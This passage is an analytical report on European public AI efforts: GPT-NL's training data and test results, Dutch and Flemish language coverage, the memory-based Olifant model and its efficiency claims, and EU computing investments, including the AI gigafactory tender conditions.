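The comparison does not prove that, as Keller partly concedes. Apertus also had a larger and different training set, and GPT-NL was tested before it was fine-tuned to follow instructions. The builders can also answer that they never wanted a model that knows many facts, since theirs is meant to work from documents. That is a fair reply on factual knowledge, but it does not explain the weak results in reading comprehension and summarising, which are what the model is for. The pilots that compare GPT-NL with the models already in use should give better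 evidence, if the ministries publish the results.

### Whether Dutch needs its own model

GPT-NL's makers base their case partly on language. On its page for prospective customers, TNO says that using other companies' models in Dutch is "little more than a translation of English data" and so fits Dutch culture and values less well. But part of GPT-NL's own training text is also translated, including the 6 billion tokens from English and Spanish videos.

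A milder version of the complaint is easier to defend. In *Les chatbots parlent-ils vraiment néerlandais ?*, Ledoux-Beaugrand (2026) says that ChatGPT and similar tools have a good command of Dutch but do not always grasp its cultural context. Flanders and the Netherlands are therefore working together on local alternatives.

Tests by NARRATE, a European research project, suggest the same. The researchers gave 57 models 718 multiple-choice questions on Flemish Dutch and 1,592 on Belgium and Flanders. The best score was 80 percent on the language and only 53 percent on the region. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough measure. Textgain, the Belgian company behind the longer report, lists downloadable models from Google, Alibaba, Mistral and others, along with some adapted to Dutch. The list does not include GPT-NL or the leading commercial models, which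 may answer questions about Flanders better.

NARRATE also found that the training text mattered more than a model's size. Some models with 3 billion parameters beat versions of Mistral with 24 billion. This supports collecting more Dutch and Flemish text, but it doesn't show that a government must train its own model on that text. Any developer, including OpenAI, can now train on GPT-NL's public collection, which may do more for everyday Dutch than GPT-NL will. It is also cheaper to adapt an existing model, as van den Bosch and his colleagues did when they retrained OpenAI's Whisper for Dutch speakers.

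The stronger argument for GPT-NL is control. Keller describes the alarm in the Netherlands in June 2026 after access to Anthropic's Fable model was abruptly removed. A model that writes good Dutch is no help to a ministry that has lost access to it. Running a model on the ministry's own servers avoids this risk, but an open-weight model from Mistral would also allow that. GPT-NL adds training text that is documented and mostly obtained with consent, which matters most to organisations that worry about copyright claims or handle confidential files.

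### Frisian, dialects and Dutch outside the Netherlands

The GPT-NL team collected text in Frisian, the country's second language, but there is very little of it, although a national model could be expected to do more for the smaller varieties than a commercial one. The unfiltered web collection that van Oort and colleagues describe has 197 million Frisian tokens, about 7 percent of its Dutch total, and GPT-NL's stricter filter removed most of that web collection. Their table of sources gives no separate figure for Frisian.

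The program that checks whether a text is Dutch may rate dialect as "less Dutch" and discard it. The team therefore looked at borderline sentences by hand and set the threshold separately for each dataset. This prevents some dialect text from being lost but does not add any.

Flemish appears mainly in 0.7 billion tokens of Belgian company bylaws. A model will learn little from these about how people in Ghent talk or what they find funny. None of the sources in the table is a Surinamese institution, although Dutch is Suriname's official language. The Dutch archives may hold papers from the colonial period, but those would be at least a century old and show little of the Dutch that people in Paramaribo speak now.

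## Public computing with conditions, and smaller models

The Dutch government pledged €13.5 million for GPT-NL, a small sum next to the EU's planned computing centres, which cost billions each. In *Conditional Computing*, a chapter from December 2024, Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch argue that public investments in AI should carry conditions on how people develop and use the technology. They leave open whether Europe should spend more or less. They call their approach conditional computing, as opposed to "relentless computing", which treats AI as an end in itself.

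They worry that public spending on computing will mainly benefit American suppliers, above all Nvidia, because none of the world's 500 fastest computers uses a European processor. They also see the AI companies' spending as speculative, with returns that may never match it. Since Europe cannot outspend these companies, they argue, it should try to get more public benefit from the money it does spend.

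### Hardware, software and talent

By 2024 the EU had set aside €2.1 billion for "AI factories", mainly to upgrade nine public supercomputers, such as MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, for training AI models. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, has since put the investment at €2.6 billion, for 19 AI factories in 16 countries. The authors want the EU to use its position as a large buyer to insist on suppliers that meet its criteria. Their example is LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that runs on hydropower and uses chips from AMD. AMD is an American company, so LUMI did little for Europe's independence, but the authors value AMD's support for open-source software.

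They may overestimate Europe's bargaining power. JUPITER, the most powerful AI factory, has the capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). In his lecture slides *The Governance of Transformers*, Ferrari puts Meta at more than 1.3 million GPUs, the specialised chips on which most large models run, and OpenAI at more than a million. A supplier with customers that large can refuse a European buyer's terms. LUMI's buyers did get what they wanted, but from a company that already offered it.

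Besides the models, the authors consider the software tools that developers use to program the chips. CUDA, Nvidia's tool, is the industry standard and ties its users to Nvidia's hardware. AMD's alternative, ROCm, is open source, and LUMI supports it. The authors conclude that one purchase can serve both openness and sustainability.

They also cite the British government, which tied its investment in the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine to a not-for-profit model to keep the vaccine affordable. They see a similar strategy in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which proposes giving small firms "computing capital" in exchange for share options or royalties. But AstraZeneca gave up profit to keep the price low, whereas a government that owns shares in an AI company gains when the company charges more. A government would have to choose between low prices and a financial return.

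Mistral is the chapter's cautionary example about talent. It ran early experiments on Leonardo, a public EU supercomputer, and later trained its model on Nvidia chips rented from CoreWeave, an American cloud company. The authors fear that without terms on commercialisation and partnerships, public computing time will help start-ups that later depend on foreign suppliers. They prefer the AI-BOOST competition, in which a committee chose four start-ups to share €1 million and eight million GPU hours on public machines. The winners' projects included machine translation for Baltic and Slavic languages and the analysis of hate speech.

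Mistral's later history weakens the example. It trained Large 4 in its own data centres, although Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026) notes that Nvidia has invested in the company. No public condition caused its move away from CoreWeave. A rule tying Mistral to Leonardo in 2023 might only have slowed the company down, unless Leonardo had offered enough computing power to make staying worthwhile.

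The authors suggest that small firms using public machines should meet conditions on privacy, non-discrimination and sustainability. The firms should also give something back, such as affordable access to the applications they build or contributions to public research.

### From the chapter to Olifant

The authors also want public money for fundamental research into alternatives to the Transformer, the network design from Google that today's leading language models use. They mention xLSTM, a newer version of a design from the 1990s, and "neuromorphic" computing, which is modelled on the brain. They also suggest methods that rely on memory, storage and CPUs, the ordinary processors in every computer. They admit that these alternatives may not scale as well as the leading models.

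Ten months later, van den Bosch and colleagues published a paper on Olifant, which needs only CPUs and a lot of memory. The chapter does not mention Olifant, but in it van den Bosch had in effect asked governments to fund the kind of research he does himself. Professors often do this, and the results are public enough for others to judge whether the money would be well spent.

### How Olifant predicts the next word

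Olifant, a memory-based language model, predicts in four steps:

1. During training, the program moves through the text one token at a time. At each position it stores the four preceding tokens together with the token that came next.
2. It calculates a weight for each of the four positions, according to how much that position helps to predict the next token. The token immediately before the gap always gets the highest weight.
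3. Given a new context, it looks for the stored contexts that differ from it least.
4. It counts which tokens followed those contexts and divides by the total, which gives the probabilities.

The difference between a new context *X* and a stored context *Y* is the sum of the weights of the positions where they do not match:

$$\Delta(X,Y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta(x_i,y_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of positions, *w* is the weight of a position, and δ is 0 if the two tokens there are the same and 1 if they differ.

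As a small invented example, suppose the program looks at three words instead of four, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. It has stored five examples and has to continue "cat drank the".

| Stored context | Next word | Positions that differ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog drank the | water | first | 0.1 |
| child drank the | milk | first | 0.1 |
| baby drank the | milk | first | 0.1 |
| cat chased the | mouse | second | 0.3 |
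| cat drank some | water | third | 0.6 |

Three examples share the smallest distance, 0.1. Two of them continue with "milk" and one with "water", so the program gives "milk" a probability of 2/3 and "water" 1/3. "Mouse" gets zero because its context is further away. "Cream" would be a sensible continuation, but it also gets zero because it never occurs in the examples. A neural network would normally give it at least a small probability.

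Comparing every new context with billions of stored ones would take too long, so Olifant arranges the examples in a tree that branches first on the last word of the context, then on the word before it, and so on. Its exact version, IB1-IG, still takes nearly a second per token after training on 100 million tokens. A faster version, TRIBL2, follows the tree as far as the words match and compares only the examples below that point. The fastest, IGTree, stops at the last match and uses the counts stored there. It also prunes branches that would not change the most likely prediction, which makes the tree 90 to 95 percent smaller.

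### The comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

Van den Bosch and colleagues trained Olifant on up to about five billion tokens of English educational web text and tested it on 512,660 tokens that were not in the training data. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-Neo, a similar family of open models, and ran all the models on CPUs.

| System | CO2 per predicted token | Tokens per second |
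|---|---|---|
| Olifant, IGTree | 0.026 mg | 739 |
| Olifant, TRIBL2 | 0.128 mg | 118 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 3.155 mg | slower than both |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 5.221 mg | slower than both |

The emissions figures are for Olifant after training on 500 million tokens, and the speeds are for Olifant after 100 million. On these figures, the two neural models emit between 25 and 200 times as much per token as Olifant. But running everything on CPUs puts the neural models at a disadvantage. The smallest GPT-2 ran about three times faster on a modest GPU than on CPUs and used about a third of the electricity. A correction of that size would narrow the gap considerably, but Olifant would still be well ahead.

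Olifant is less accurate, and Van den Bosch and colleagues say its best results only approach those of GPT-2. By their fitted formula, TRIBL2 predicts about 31 percent of tokens correctly after five billion tokens of training, and its accuracy rises by about 7 percentage points with every tenfold increase in text. They estimate that it would reach 47.7 percent with a trillion tokens, but this assumes the trend continues far beyond their measurements. The less favourable of their two fitted lines gives 39.2 percent. In her Utrecht thesis, *Eco-friendly LLMs*, Risco Patón (2025) found 9 to 18 percent accuracy for IGTree and higher accuracy for the Transformers.

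Perplexity measures how much probability a model gave to the tokens that actually came next. TRIBL2 appears to do better than GPT-2 on this measure, but the comparison is biased in Olifant's favor. The paper openly explains that the calculation leaves out every token to which TRIBL2 gave zero probability, like "cream" in the example. The omitted tokens made up 58 percent of all tokens after training on 100 million, and still 37 percent after 5.5 billion.

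*Lecture + demo*, the University of Groningen's announcement of a talk by van den Bosch in February 2026, puts the electricity for training at about a thousandth of what Transformers need. The paper's own figures suggest a smaller saving. It estimates that training Olifant on as much text as BLOOM would emit 49 kilograms of CO2, about a five-hundredth of the 24.7 tonnes emitted in training BLOOM. Nobody has trained an Olifant of that size, and memory would be a problem. TRIBL2 takes up 53 gigabytes after a billion tokens and 93 after two billion. At that rate it would need about 14 terabytes for BLOOM's 350 billion, while the largest machines the team used had eight.

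GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are old and tiny by current standards, and the comparison covers only next-token prediction. Nobody has shown that Olifant can answer questions, summarise a letter, follow instructions or write a working program, as current assistants do. It uses four tokens of context, compared with 1,024 for GPT-2, so it cannot take the topic of the previous sentence into account. Widening the window to 16 words helped only a little. The announcement describes Olifant as a demonstration that "less greedy" methods exist, and it succeeds as one. Its makers also suggest a practical use in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and a large one checks them.

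Olifant's clearest advantage is transparency. When TRIBL2 wrongly continued "membrane was synthesized" with "by" instead of "through", the researchers could list the 20 stored examples behind the mistake. They could also label each example with its source document, which would give a complete record of where the data came from. But TRIBL2 can reproduce more than 80 percent of the tokens in its training text. The Dutch news publishers required GPT-NL's builders to guard against such reproduction, so a memory-based model would suit freely licensed text much better than the publishers' text.

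### The case for a large European model

The Brussels think tank CEPS wanted a large model instead. Its *Launching an ‘AI moonshot’ to develop a European large language model* (2024) starts from the observation that scale matters in AI. With most investments, each extra euro brings in a little less than the one before. Language models, on this account, have a threshold, and a model below it is not a relevant addition to the market. If that is right, a cheap model can be the more wasteful choice, because nobody uses it and the public values built into it therefore protect nobody.

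CEPS added that whoever builds the leading models makes the design choices and sets the prices for everyone else, and that an early lead is hard to undo. It therefore proposed a joint European mission on the scale of the Apollo programme. One estimate put the cost of a permanent "CERN for AI" at €100 billion over six years, but CEPS thought Europe could build a language model sooner and for much less.

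GPT-NL's weak test results are consistent with the idea of a threshold but do not prove it. A small model can still be good enough for a narrow job such as sorting documents. CEPS accepted this, since it asked for a model in three sizes: one for phones, a cheap one for frequent tasks, and a very large one in the range of GPT-4. It also wanted the model to be open source and its training data disclosed. It agreed with van den Bosch and his co-authors about openness, but not about whether Europe should join the AI race.

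Mistral Large 4 is very probably better than the GPT-4 of early 2024, and anyone can download it, so Europe now has a large model that no government had to train. But it doesn't meet CEPS's request for disclosed training data, and the best American models are now well ahead of it.

In *European Public AI Policy Brief*, published by Open Future, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) want both a family of public models that are permanently open source and stay at or near the frontier, and smaller models for particular needs. One of the projects they would coordinate is OpenEuroLLM, the consortium behind Prelude 9B. Prelude has nine billion parameters, about a third as many as GPT-NL and less than a hundredth as many as Mistral Large 4. OpenEuroLLM has delivered the openness Tarkowski and Sieker ask for, but not yet a model near the frontier.

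### Whether spending on computing has paid off

The 2024 warning that the returns might disappoint has held up badly with regard to the technology. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Computing power is not the only cause of such gains, but the companies that spent most on it now have the strongest models.

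The financial return is still uncertain. Five American companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), and the build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Some leases run for 30 years, so it may be a long time before anyone knows whether the investment was sound.

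Neither fact settles what Europe should do. As models become more capable, Europe loses more by going without them, which supports CEPS's argument. But the EU's plans amount to about a hundredth of the American commitments, which supports the authors' view that Europe cannot win on volume.

### Seven gigafactories and their conditions

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that about €10 billion would be public money and private investors would supply the rest. So far the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states must at least match.

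Stan says each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, but the figures in the tender documents are mostly lower. Four medium sites would each start with the equivalent of 25,000 H100 chips and grow to 75,000, while three large ones would each start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. The total would be 220,000 at first and 600,000 after expansion. EU money for the expansion depends on a long-term budget that member states have not yet agreed on.

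The Commission wants the sites to open by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for the medium ones until 4 February 2027, because some governments needed more time to arrange their contributions.

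The legal basis is *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). The regulation and the tender together contain several conditions of the kind the authors asked for, though not all are binding.

| Aim in *Conditional Computing* | Rule for the gigafactories | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for public purposes and small firms | Public bodies and small firms' innovation projects use the EU's share of computing time free of charge | Required |
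| Open models | The EU may give free time to projects that build open frontier models, which must then be widely available | Optional |
| Sustainability | Sites must follow best practice in energy and water efficiency | Required, in general terms |
| Open-source software | A European software stack within four years of opening, open source "as much as possible" | Expected |
| Less dependence on Nvidia | European chips by the second phase | Encouraged |
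| Companies share the benefits | No such rule in the Regulation | Absent |

A public governance body must also approve any change in a gigafactory's control or strategic purpose. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip suppliers, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Much of the hardware money will therefore go to American companies, as the authors feared.

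The promise of free use is also limited to the EU's own share of the computing time. That share is proportional to the EU's contribution, which the Regulation caps at 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. Companies that pay for the rest can train closed models there and sell them at any price. The tender lets a gigafactory sign up the large American cloud companies as "anchor customers". These customers may not have to meet the overall sovereignty conditions, although they are still screened as users.

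The reason is commercial. Europe has few AI companies that could use the full capacity of such a site, and Open Future warns that without enough European demand the gigafactories will either stand idle or lease their capacity to the big companies. Public money would then lower the costs of the firms Europe wants to depend on less. Tarkowski and Sieker would rather have the sites serve many smaller users and offer permanent storage for open datasets and models, as well as public services for running those models.

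In his slides, Ferrari objects that nobody has a framework for checking whether public spending on AI benefits society. He points to research funding, where scientists who do not meet the funder's standards for sharing data get no money. The Regulation requires a yearly audit of how the EU's computing time was used, but that audit will not measure what the public gained. EuroHPC JU's governing board still has to set the terms for that time, and it could require publication of the resulting models.
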